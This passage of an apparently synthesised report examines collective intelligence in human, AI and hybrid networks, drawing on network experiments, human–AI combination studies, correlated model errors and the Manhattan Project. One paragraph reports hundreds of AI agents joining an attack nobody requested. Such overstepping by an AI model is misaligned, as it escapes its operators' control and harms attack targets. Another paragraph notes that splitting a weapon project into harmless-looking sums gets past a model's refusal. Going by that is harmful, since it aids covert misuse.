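People don't necessarily copy as mechanically as Lazer and Friedman's agents. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) tested human groups with a guessing game. Players repeatedly guessed a number, received a score, and could see the guesses and scores of their neighbours in the network. Some networks linked everyone to everyone. In others, players saw mainly those next to them, and "small-world" networks had a few links between distant neighbourhoods.

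In the 2005 version of the study, when the scores had a single peak, groups found it fastest if everyone could see everything. On harder problems, the small-world groups did better, according to a Newswise press release. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* adds that as problems became more rugged, the advantage shifted towards networks in which news takes more steps to travel. In one of the experiments, people converged on similar guesses even when an equally good alternative was available, so they were clearly influenced by each other and not just by the scores.

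In 2012, Winter Mason, who had led that study, got a different result with Duncan Watts. They ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people searched a map for oil. The map was rugged, with one main peak hidden among many smaller bumps, which should have favoured slow networks. As expected, people did better in a network than on their own, but fast networks beat slow ones. Mason and Watts attributed this to how players chose between exploring and copying, which depended partly on the network.

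Every player in these networks saw the results of exactly three others, so the experiment varied how quickly news could cross the group but not how much of it each person received. This makes it a good test of the theory that slow networks are better for complex problems, and a less direct test of whether people should communicate less. The experiment's main result was the opposite of what the theory predicts, although *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* lists it among the evidence for the theory.

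How people learn from each other may partly explain the disagreement. The same synthesis cites work by Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic, which found that the best network depended on how people copied each other. Fast networks worked well with a cautious rule, such as adopting what most neighbours do, because it keeps several solutions in use for longer. Slow networks worked well when people copied the best performer they could see. Results were worst when a fast network was combined with fast copying, or a slow network with slow copying. Restricting communication among people who already ignore each other would therefore make things worse.

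In a 2016 experiment, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd compared fully and partly connected groups of the same size on a task in which the best innovations combined separate lines of work. People in fully connected groups copied whoever was most successful and soon had much the same solutions. Partly connected groups kept more variety and developed complex solutions that the fully connected groups never produced.

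Suppose two kinds of drug each take several steps to improve, and the best treatment mixes the improved versions of both. If everyone switches to whichever drug is ahead after the first step, nobody develops the other. Two teams that rarely talk might develop one each, but they would still have to meet at some point, or nobody would try the mixture.

These results mostly fit a general pattern in which some communication is nearly always better than none, and the best amount tends to be lower for rugged problems than for smooth ones. The best amount can also change during the work. The synthesis reports that a network that starts sparse and gradually becomes denser can beat any fixed network, because people explore separately before they pool their findings. Asking colleagues to write down their ideas before a meeting is a crude version of this.

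### Groups of language models

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* finds much the same pattern in groups of language models. Moderately sparse networks give the best results, because models with too few links can't pool their information, while too many links spread every mistake to every model. Much of the information the models exchange is also redundant, and researchers can remove it with little loss. Extra rounds of debate can make a group less accurate, as it settles on a confident but wrong answer.

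Models that exchange opinions tend to converge on the accurate answer, apparently because their training biases them towards it, whereas people are more likely to split into camps. But operators can also copy a model as often as they like, and the opinions of many near-identical copies may only appear independent, so a company that asks the same model a hundred times gets something closer to one opinion than to a hundred.

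These groups are made of general agents, so they are not hybrid networks in this report's sense. They still suggest that too much communication can harm a group for reasons beyond the human tendency to conform, although models trained on human writing may have picked up some of that tendency. For mixed groups of people and AI, the synthesis offers mostly conjectures. One is that closely linked AI systems may agree with each other before the people have started to explore, which would call for deliberate pauses at a human pace. The insurer in the first example would avoid this problem because its four tools can't communicate with each other.

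### When each member has the whole problem

A defender of the bandwidth claim can accept nearly all of this, because none of these studies involved a solution too big for one member to hold. In the search studies, a guess was one number, a drilling site was a point on a map, and each of Lazer and Friedman's agents held all 20 choices at once. The agents choosing between a cat and a bird could also hold every belief the task required. Members needed each other because there were many solutions to try or because the evidence was scattered.

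The harder case is a problem whose parts interact so closely that someone must consider them together, but which is too large for any one person. Suppose a design has ten thousand parts, and changing any of them affects hundreds of others in ways nobody can summarise. Splitting the designers into isolated teams would produce many different partial designs, but nobody would see how the parts fit together, and each team would keep spoiling the others' work.

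Any cut that divides a network into two groups has a capacity, which is the total amount of information the links across it can carry. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* cites a mathematical result showing that, when members have to compute a shared answer, the cut with the lowest capacity limits how fast they can do it, however capable they are. The synthesis conjectures that in hybrid groups this cut usually runs between the people and the AI systems. Communication complexity gives a similar reason to expect difficulty when an answer depends on most of what both sides know.

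Where sparse links help, a single large mind could benefit from them too. Even with fast internal channels, it could work on ten approaches separately and compare them at the end. It might settle on one too early, as a well-connected group can, but its builders could make it leave the channels idle for a while. A company that needs more bandwidth between its members has no equivalent way to get it.

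## What AI tools add to a group of people

An AI tool can change how much people need to tell each other, though it can't make them talk or read faster. It might do a subtask, store information, direct people's attention, translate between specialists, summarise, or correct errors. Some of these functions ease a bandwidth limit, while others only add labour, as another employee would.

### Labour and bandwidth

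A tool that does a subtask mostly adds labour. The insurer's forecasting tool may do the work of many actuaries, but the staff get the same sort of report that the actuaries would have sent. The exception is work that can't be divided, such as, perhaps, planning routes for a thousand delivery vans at once. A tool that can handle a bigger piece of such work than any person can lets the group attempt tasks that were too big for it before. A tool that corrects errors also mostly adds labour, as the evaluator did who watched the other navigators on some navy ships.

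A shared memory eases the limit when it lets information arrive before anyone needs it, as the Palau's chart did, but it can also hinder the group. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical port whose AI system keeps favouring a crane because it was reliable in the past, despite recent wear. People naturally forget irrelevant details, whereas a system that keeps everything can overwhelm its operators with alerts.

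AI tools may save people the most time by directing their attention. In the worst case, the two analysts with a million yes/no answers each needed hours on the telephone to find out whether they had both answered "yes" to any question. If both lists are in files, the million bits still have to move, but they move between computers, and a program can compare the lists in moments. It can then report the position of a shared "yes" in 20 bits, or about half a second of speech.

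This only works for things people have written down. An analyst who has the list only in their head still needs seven hours to dictate it. The comparison also happens inside one machine with fast internal links, which such problems need according to the bandwidth claim. But a hybrid network can contain such machines, and a program that compares two lists is a very narrow tool.

Summaries save reading time. At 250 words a minute, a 9,000-word file of complaints takes 36 minutes to read, and a 300-word summary takes just over one. People still read at the same speed, but more of what they read is relevant. However, nobody can safely shorten information without knowing what its reader will need. A summary of the insurer's complaints might leave out that eleven callers had misread the same letter, the one detail the person in charge of letters would have wanted.

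Using AI tools also takes a good deal of communication. Colleagues who know each other leave a lot unsaid, but according to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, AI systems work best with explicit, detailed instructions, and people have to check the results often. Users who expect the system to fill in the gaps, as a colleague would, tend to fail.

### Translating between specialists

An experiment at Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, gives some evidence about translation. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes how 791 employees each spent a day between May and July 2024 developing ideas for their own parts of the business. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. About half could use a chatbot built on GPT-4. Experts who did not know who had used AI then scored the proposals.

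| Who did the work | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 6% |
| A pair | 0.24 | 10% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 8% |
| A pair with AI | 0.39 | 15% |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Pairs with AI produced the most outstanding proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI, both on this measure and on average quality, could easily be due to chance.

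Without AI, technical people working alone proposed technical solutions and commercial people proposed commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Pairs without AI also tended to propose solutions that were strongly technical or strongly commercial, perhaps depending on which partner had more influence, while pairs with AI proposed more balanced ones. So the chatbot seems to have partly substituted for a colleague from the other department. Finding a hidden link between economics and physics would be a bigger step, but the result suggests how a tool could help, since the output of a model trained on both subjects can include a point that neither specialist would have thought to ask about.

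The experts may have rewarded extra detail, since proposals written with AI were more than twice as long. Everyone began with five ideas and developed one, and people with AI were worse at choosing which. They chose their best idea about 37 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI. The AI users still ended up with better ideas, because all five of theirs were better to begin with.

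Working alone with AI can also go badly. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a study in which people who worked alone with AI and spent too little time checking its output at first scored 38 to 44 per cent lower than human teams on quality, novelty and usefulness.

### Better than a person, worse than the better of the two

The Procter & Gamble experiment didn't test the chatbot alone, so it can't show whether the people added anything to it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

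On average, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Beating the better of the two is the equivalent of strong synergy in human groups, and the typical combination did not achieve it. Combinations beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI on their own, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

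One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks, and two of them show both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, which requires knowing when to overrule the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, and that people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't tell when the AI is wrong. Some people accept nearly everything the AI suggests, and others ignore it. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

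Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, though this gain could be due to chance. Most companies divide a job into parts in advance, but only three experiments did this with people and AI, which is too few to judge by. The analysis also had to leave out any job that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, so, like the experiments on human groups, it probably understates what organisations can do.

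The results are also old by the standards of AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) classes most of the systems as non-generative, meaning they classified or predicted things rather than writing or drawing. Newer models do much more of the creative work on which combinations of people and AI seemed to gain, and they outperform people at many more decisions. If the old pattern holds, a person with the final say will now more often make the result worse than the AI's own answer, even though that person does better with the AI than without it.

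### When a second judge helps

How much AI tools add to a group depends largely on whether they make the same mistakes as the people in it. Suppose two judges look at the same 100 medical scans and each get 80 right. When they agree, their answer stands. When they disagree, a third judge decides, and gets 80 per cent of the disputed scans right. If the first two judges make identical mistakes, the group gets 80 scans right. If they have no mistakes in common, they agree correctly on 60 scans and the third judge gets 32 of the other 40 right, for a total of 92.

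| Scans both judges get wrong | Correlation of their errors | Scans in dispute | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 16 | 85 |
| 4 | 0 | 32 | 90 |
| 0 | −0.25 | 40 | 92 |

If the judges get the same 20 scans wrong, the second judge doesn't improve the final score. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 4 scans on average, and the final score rises to about 90. In general, if both are wrong about *q* scans, the final score is 92 − 0.6*q*.

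The third judge is essential because two equally good judges are no better than one unless something better than chance settles their disputes. If a coin settled them, half of the disputed scans would come out right and the score would be 80 in every row. A second judge with different errors is useful because the disputes show which scans need another look.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. An AI system was one of the first two judges, and people were the other two. Using three separate judgements was more accurate on all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, than the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides.

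The advised people were too stubborn. When the AI contradicted them and was right, they took its advice only 34 per cent of the time. A second person who had not seen the advice sided with the AI in 71 per cent of such cases. But the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 80 per cent for the advised people.

On these averages, the AI and the first person disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those disputes, or 62 per cent. The second person's decisions were also right about 62 per cent of the time, so accepting the AI's answer in every dispute would have worked about as well on average, without any people. The combination beat the AI alone in some of the data sets, but eight of the ten data sets date from 2022 or earlier, and a newer AI system would be harder to beat.

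### Doctors and language models

Combining answers works better when a question has many possible answers, because two judges who are both wrong seldom give the same answer. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 40,762 responses from physicians to 2,133 written descriptions of patients, and gave the same descriptions to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

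Physicians could rank several diagnoses, and each model ranked five. A program gave each diagnosis one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. It weighted the points by how accurate that physician or model usually was, then added them up for each diagnosis.

Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone. Four of the five models beat the average physician, but adding even one physician's answer improved every model's result. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of those. An individual physician missed the correct diagnosis in 49 per cent of cases, and a model listed it in 31 to 51 per cent of those.

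The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. AI companies train their models on much of the same text, which would explain this. A company that replaces its physicians with a second and third model may therefore get less variety than one would expect from the number of models.

Combining the physicians' and models' diagnoses required very little communication. The medical dictionary that Zöller and colleagues used has about 83,000 disorders, so a list of five diagnoses contains around 82 bits, roughly as much information as two seconds of speech. The physicians never saw the models' answers or discussed a case with anyone. Each physician and model diagnosed the cases separately, and the group's advantage came from adding up their short lists.

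These models are now two or three years old. Adding a physician's answer helped the best model least, so the benefit has probably shrunk as models have improved. It would disappear only if new models no longer missed the cases that physicians catch. Zöller and colleagues also regard the gains they measured as an upper limit, because editors may have chosen the cases partly for their teaching value.

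In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians could see a newer system's suggestions as they worked. They improved most on the rarest diseases, where they did worst alone. But they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the system's wrong one, which couldn't have happened when a program combined separate answers.

### When everyone uses the same tool

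A physician who reads a model's answer before writing their own is likely to repeat some of its mistakes. In the two-judge example, going from 4 shared errors to 12 halves the gain from combining the judges. Errors can also be shared when nobody looks at anyone else's work. The insurer's four tools come from different suppliers, but if they were all built on the same model, they could be wrong about the same customers, and staff might take their agreement as confirmation.

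Ideas can become more uniform too. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report with either another person or an AI partner. The AI could do everything in the shared workspace except submit the advertisement, so it was closer to a general agent than to a narrow tool. Teams with an AI partner made 50 per cent more advertisements per person. These advertisements had better text but worse images, and were more alike. When Ju and Aral ran the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them about five million times, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

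People delegated more work to an AI partner than to a human one, and those who delegated more produced better but less varied text. The link between delegation and the text is only a correlation, since people chose how much to delegate. Still, it matters for groups searching for solutions to hard problems, because a thousand employees who all take their first idea from the same tool may be exploring much less than they seem to be.

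AI can also make people's mistakes less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) measured how often people diagnosing cancer made the same errors. The score for shared errors fell from 47 to 26 when an AI system helped during the task, and combining several people's diagnoses by majority vote then brought a larger gain. One possible explanation is that some images mislead nearly everyone, and once the AI corrects those mistakes, the ones that remain differ more from person to person. So a tool whose errors differ from those of its users can make a group's remaining mistakes more varied, at least while people keep some judgement of their own.

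### Three bots and seventeen people

Even a simple tool can help a group. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people to play a colouring game in networks of 20. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could see only their direct neighbours' colours. The group won if, within five minutes, no two neighbours had the same colour.

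Groups often got stuck in colour arrangements that no single person could improve by changing, even though better arrangements existed. Someone with one green, one orange and one purple neighbour will clash with one of them whichever colour they choose. The clash ends only if a neighbour changes, and a neighbour who has no clash of their own sees no reason to change.

In some games, three simple programs (bots) replaced three people. The bots reduced clashes with their neighbours when they could, but some of them also picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. Only one of the nine combinations of randomness and position clearly helped, with bots in the three best-connected positions picking at random 10 per cent of the time. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 for groups of people only, and the median time fell from 232 seconds to 103.

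A further experiment with 340 people, who knew that they were playing with bots, produced similar times, which makes it less likely that the one success among nine combinations was luck. Unresolvable clashes also became rarer between people who had no link to a bot, apparently because the bots' odd choices made the central players more willing to try something different.

This help fits none of the six kinds. The bots had no special knowledge, and each choice of colour conveyed at most 1.6 bits. They improved the group by making some random choices, which disrupted it slightly in the right places. Bots that never chose at random did not help, and too much randomness spread confusion through the network.

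Bots can also change who deals with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played a game in which cooperation usually declines over time. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60 to 79 per cent. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* warns that a system with this sort of control imposes its objective on the whole network, so a badly chosen objective affects everyone.

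### One person and many machines

Most of these experiments involve one person with one tool, or a few answers. Companies use more complicated arrangements, and the same synthesis describes several that were unimportant or absent in all-human and all-AI groups. Its predictions about the arrangements below are conjectures.

One person can direct many AI systems. Output grows with the number of systems, but that person still has to check it. If checking a letter takes two minutes, they can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If a second drafting tool raises the output to 480 letters a day, they must either leave half unchecked or spend only one minute on each.

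A person can also filter what goes into and out of a cluster of AI systems, which the synthesis calls gatekeeping. This is useful when the danger is too much poor or repetitive material. If the danger is an error that nobody notices, a person can supervise the cluster by checking its results for mistakes. At the insurer, a manager might keep the five of fifty draft letters that led to the fewest phone calls. This would be competent gatekeeping, but it wouldn't address whether the letters mislead customers.

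In other companies, a tool handles the routine cases and passes the hard ones to people. If it passes on only the cases it is unsure about, people never see the ones it gets confidently wrong. A tool can also pass information between departments that hardly talk to each other. This spreads ideas faster, but the tool compresses the information, may distort it, and can make the departments think more alike. The company may be worse off if the departments had been working on different solutions because they were separate.

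*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) proposes that research teams face a similar bottleneck in evaluating work together. It also cites a field experiment on how to organise people's use of AI, conducted with 388 employees at Gap Inc. Encouraging employees to treat AI as a thought partner brought gains mainly at the top of the quality range. This fits the pattern at Procter & Gamble, where people with AI had better ideas to choose from but were worse at choosing.

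Part of the bottleneck goes away when a program can do the checking. If a tool proposes ten thousand delivery timetables and another program calculates the cost of each, a person only has to read the best few. The insurer has no program that can judge whether a letter treats an old customer fairly.

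## Whether a mixed network could reach dangerous capability

A network can be dangerous without being a superintelligence, since it only has to be good enough at one harmful thing. For example, the Manhattan Project, a human organisation, had built atomic bombs by 1945 without any AI.

### The Manhattan Project

The United States Army took over the effort to build an atomic bomb in the summer of 1942. It tested one in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August, killing more than a hundred thousand people. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, and very few of them knew what it was for. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each worker to know only what their job required.

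Young women, many just out of high school, sat at panels in a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and turned knobs to keep needles in the right range. Nobody told them what the machines were making. The operators won a production race against the physicists who had developed the machines, reportedly because the physicists kept stopping to find out why a needle had moved.

Ignorance did more harm where the work left room for ideas. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, young recruits ran long calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. The physicist Richard Feynman, who came to lead the group, later recalled that it had finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell the recruits what they were working on, they invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months, nine times the old rate.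 Feynman also described a visit to Oak Ridge, where workers who had not been told the relevant physics were storing uranium in a way that risked an accidental chain reaction. A short explanation fixed the problem in both cases, so the ban on talking had caused the harm.

Groves made one large exception when Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded him to let the scientists there discuss the whole design with each other. The work that was hardest to divide therefore had the project's best communication channels, as the weaker form of the bandwidth claim would predict, though these were still conversations and blackboards.

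The Manhattan Project was not a superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues' standard. It also had people in charge, since a government had chosen the goal and a few people understood the whole plan. It is therefore decisive evidence only about capability. People whose communication was deliberately restricted, and whose best computing tools were punched-card machines, built a catastrophic weapon in three years.

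### What better tools would save

Narrow AI tools would have saved the Manhattan Project little money. The project cost about $1.9 billion, and more than four-fifths of that went on the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos and other research accounted for about 8 per cent, so tools that did all the research for free would have cut the total to about $1.75 billion. Amdahl's law describes the same limit on the time saved by speeding up one part of a task. The tools might have saved more time than money, since the plants had to be designed before they could be built, but construction itself would have taken just as long.

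The saving is much larger when the dangerous thing is itself information, such as software for breaking into computers, because nearly all the cost is thinking. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of computing for a fixed piece of AI work falls by a factor of four every year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The prices that AI companies charge for a given level of performance have recently fallen even faster, by a factor of five to thirteen a year. Genewein and colleagues' list of jobs that could become cheap includes finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafting the repairs.

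An AI system did that job autonomously, so it is not an example of narrow tool use. A hybrid network would benefit less from the same fall in prices, because it also pays people. Suppose a project spends $1 million on computing and $1 million on wages. If the price of computing falls fourfold each year, then after five years the computing costs about $1,000 but the wages still cost $1 million, so the total has only halved. To cut costs much further, the network has to employ fewer people.

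Employing fewer people also makes a dangerous project easier to hide. Suppose each person who understands what the project is for has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is about 0.004 per cent with a thousand such people, 37 per cent with a hundred, and 90 per cent with ten. Groves kept the number small by keeping people ignorant, which slowed some of them down ninefold. A project that used tools for the routine work could tell everyone who remained what it was for. This seems to me the most worrying thing that narrow tools add, and it doesn't require them to be better than people at anything.

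### A patchwork needs a planner

In the Manhattan Project, Groves and his staff divided the work. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how a group of AI agents might divide work without human managers. In its example, someone asks for a financial report. One agent divides up the job, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes code to look for trends. The first agent then assembles the report, which none of them could have produced alone.

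Businesses have a reason to build groups like this, because the most capable models cost too much for most jobs and a cheap specialist is often good enough. How many specialists a group includes depends on the cost of connecting them, which shared technical standards are lowering. At the insurer, staff carry results between the four tools partly because connecting the tools would be a nuisance. The paper also warns that general ability could arrive suddenly if someone introduced a better coordinating program to a network that already had the necessary specialists.

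Part of the case for patchwork AGI is out of date. The paper notes that most models could not yet finish software tasks that take a person three hours, but the leading models can now finish tasks that take about a week. A single agent therefore needs fewer partners than it did, though this does not affect the argument from cost.

People can also be part of the patchwork. The paper counts a system as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if AI agents set the objectives, coordinate the work and give people only narrow jobs, which reverses the usual roles of people and software in a company. Without this restriction, allowing human help would make the idea trivial, because any large company with computers might qualify.

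This hybrid case fails if every AI part is a narrow tool, because something else then has to choose the objectives and divide the work. A program that does both over many kinds of task is a general agent. If people do both, the network is an organisation with good software. Such an organisation may be extremely dangerous, as the Manhattan Project was, but it is not what the paper describes.

Even if it is organized as a market, a hybrid network can take on only those jobs that some of its people, perhaps with help, know how to break up. The paper allows that agents could buy skills from each other with no central coordinator, and prices can direct a great deal of work that nobody has planned as a whole. But a market responds to what its buyers want, and in a market of people and narrow tools, those wants come from people or from targets that people once set. Such a target can keep steering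 the tools after everyone has forgotten about it, which matters for the question of whose goals the network serves, but it can't work out how to divide a new kind of job. This limits what the network can do, but it doesn't rule out dangerous projects such as building atomic bombs.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) is more optimistic about mixed networks. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better brains. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's life. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They expect the next leap to come from shifting combinations of people and AI agents.

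The example of the scribe fits hybrid networks well because a clay tablet is about as narrow as a tool can be. But like the example of the Oak Ridge operators, it shows only that a system can do something its members don't understand. Some of the other support is weaker. Evans and colleagues cite the 2010 study of the c factor, which compared groups with each other and not with their best members. They also report that some reasoning models do better on hard problems by simulating a debate among several points of view. That debate takes place inside one model, where bandwidth is hardly a constraint, so it is weak evidence about people and tools that communicate by email.

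The multi-agent route to superintelligence in Genewein and colleagues' report depends even more on fast communication. Their AI agents could exchange so much information that an artificial chief executive might in effect talk to every employee, and the company would need few layers of management. The report leaves open how much a group of near-identical models gains beyond working in parallel. A hybrid network benefits from having more varied members, but its human members exchange information more slowly than AI agents could.

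### A thousand steps in a row

Dividing a job into many small steps also lets errors accumulate. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, a worker gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing without a mistake is again 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent (one run in 23,000).

Now suppose five workers attempt each step separately and the majority answer goes forward. The vote goes wrong only if at least three of them do. There are ten ways to choose which three, so the chance is roughly

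10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.00001.

The chance of completing all 1,000 steps is then about 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99 per cent. Five times the labour has raised that chance from almost zero, without any worker becoming better at the task.

This depends on the workers making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all five get some of the same steps wrong, while each still gets 99 per cent of steps right overall.

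| Share of each worker's errors that all five make together | Runs with no mistake in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 37% |
| Half | 0.7% |
| All | 0.004% |

If even a tenth of the errors are shared, most runs fail. Adding more voters of the same kind would not help, because they would make the same errors.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

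Voting among models can therefore be less accurate than asking the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting provides no way to identify which model to trust.

Copies of a single model are worse still. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

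*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts the correlation between agents running on the same model at about 0.68, which makes ten of them worth 1.4. Ten such agents trading in a prediction market were right 67.6 per cent of the time, and one agent alone was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

Combining models chosen for their differences reduces errors slightly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten sets of questions, but by at most 4.3 answers in a hundred. People may be a better source of variety, as they were when physicians and language models diagnosed the same patients, but people don't want to check a thousand small steps by hand.

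### A million steps without a mistake

In one experiment, voting among copies of a single model worked extremely well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER and gave it the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

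MAKER gave each move to a fresh call to a small, cheap language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the new position, which went into the next prompt. For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and the wrong votes all agree, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

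1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

At 99 per cent accuracy and a lead of three votes, the vote fails about once in 970,000 moves, so a run of this length would be perfect only a third of the time. Requiring a lead of four makes failures 99 times rarer and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99 per cent. Longer runs therefore need little extra voting, since the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The model was more accurate than 99 per cent, with roughly one error in a thousand among its shorter answers, and a lead of three was enough for MAKER to make every move correctly.

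Shared errors nearly caused problems even here. A few positions repeatedly confused the model for no obvious reason, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that very long or badly formatted answers were a sign of confusion, so they had the system discard these and ask the model again. This greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

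In MAKER, each call to the model did one small job and set no goals, so the model served as a narrow tool. An ordinary program passed the results along and counted the votes. This is a clear case of narrow parts completing a task that none could have completed alone, with no general agent in charge.

But people had already supplied the strategy and divided the puzzle into moves, which was the part that needed insight. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues say they set out to test whether models can carry out a plan, and they treat finding one as a separate ability. Their method needs steps small enough that the model is likely to give the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely. Nobody has divided drug discovery or corporate strategy into steps like that. A preliminary version that also divided the problem into steps gave promising results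 on multiplying large numbers.

If a person had needed ten seconds to carry each position from one call to the next, the puzzle would have taken 364 eight-hour working days. Extra staff would not have helped, because each move depends on the one before. A hybrid network can therefore use long chains only where the tools connect directly, with people at the start, at the end and at a few checkpoints.

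Meyerson and colleagues suggest that such systems would be safer than one powerful model, because each part gets very little information and is easier to audit. That may be true of accidents and of plots among the parts, but it is less reassuring about deliberate misuse by people. A model might refuse to help build a weapon, but it has no reason to refuse if it is given only a harmless-looking sum, much as the Oak Ridge operators didn't know what their work was for.

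### Two million agents and a counting game

Gathering many capable agents in one place is not enough to make any of this happen. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, looked for collective intelligence on Moltbook, a social network used by more than two million AI agents. They added their own agents, which posed as ordinary users and posted three kinds of task.

The hardest were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems. Two of the models that commonly powered agents on the site, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 7.0 and 15.7 per cent of them right when working alone. The agents on Moltbook got four questions right (0.19 per cent), counting every question that received at least one correct comment. They left no comments on 98.4 per cent of the posts.

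Of the 35 questions that did get comments, 11.4 per cent had at least one correct comment, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on 8.6 per cent. The two models working alone scored 14.3 and 20.0 per cent on the same questions. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many simply praised the question. Li and colleagues then removed the comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three did better than without the comments, five did worse and one did the same.

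The other tasks were much easier:

| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | What the replies were like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a school maths problem whose facts are spread over several comments | 103 | 93 | 12 attempts, 11 of them correct |
| Read the last number in a thread and post the next one | 50 | 35 | 17 replies, 6 of them correct |

The maths task is the most informative. Agents that tried to combine facts from different comments nearly always succeeded, so the group lacked willingness rather than ability. Nobody had assigned these agents to answer, and people in a crowded railway station would probably do no better if someone called out a question. Kasparov's opponents were volunteers too, but they all wanted to win the same game, and Irina Krush kept track of the arguments.

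The result is strong evidence against the idea that a network will become intelligent just by growing large enough, but it provides very little evidence about networks that somebody has organised. It may also stop holding, since the evaluator METR found that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack that nobody had asked them to carry out. A hybrid network would still depend on its people for whatever organisation it has.

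### Organisations that improve themselves

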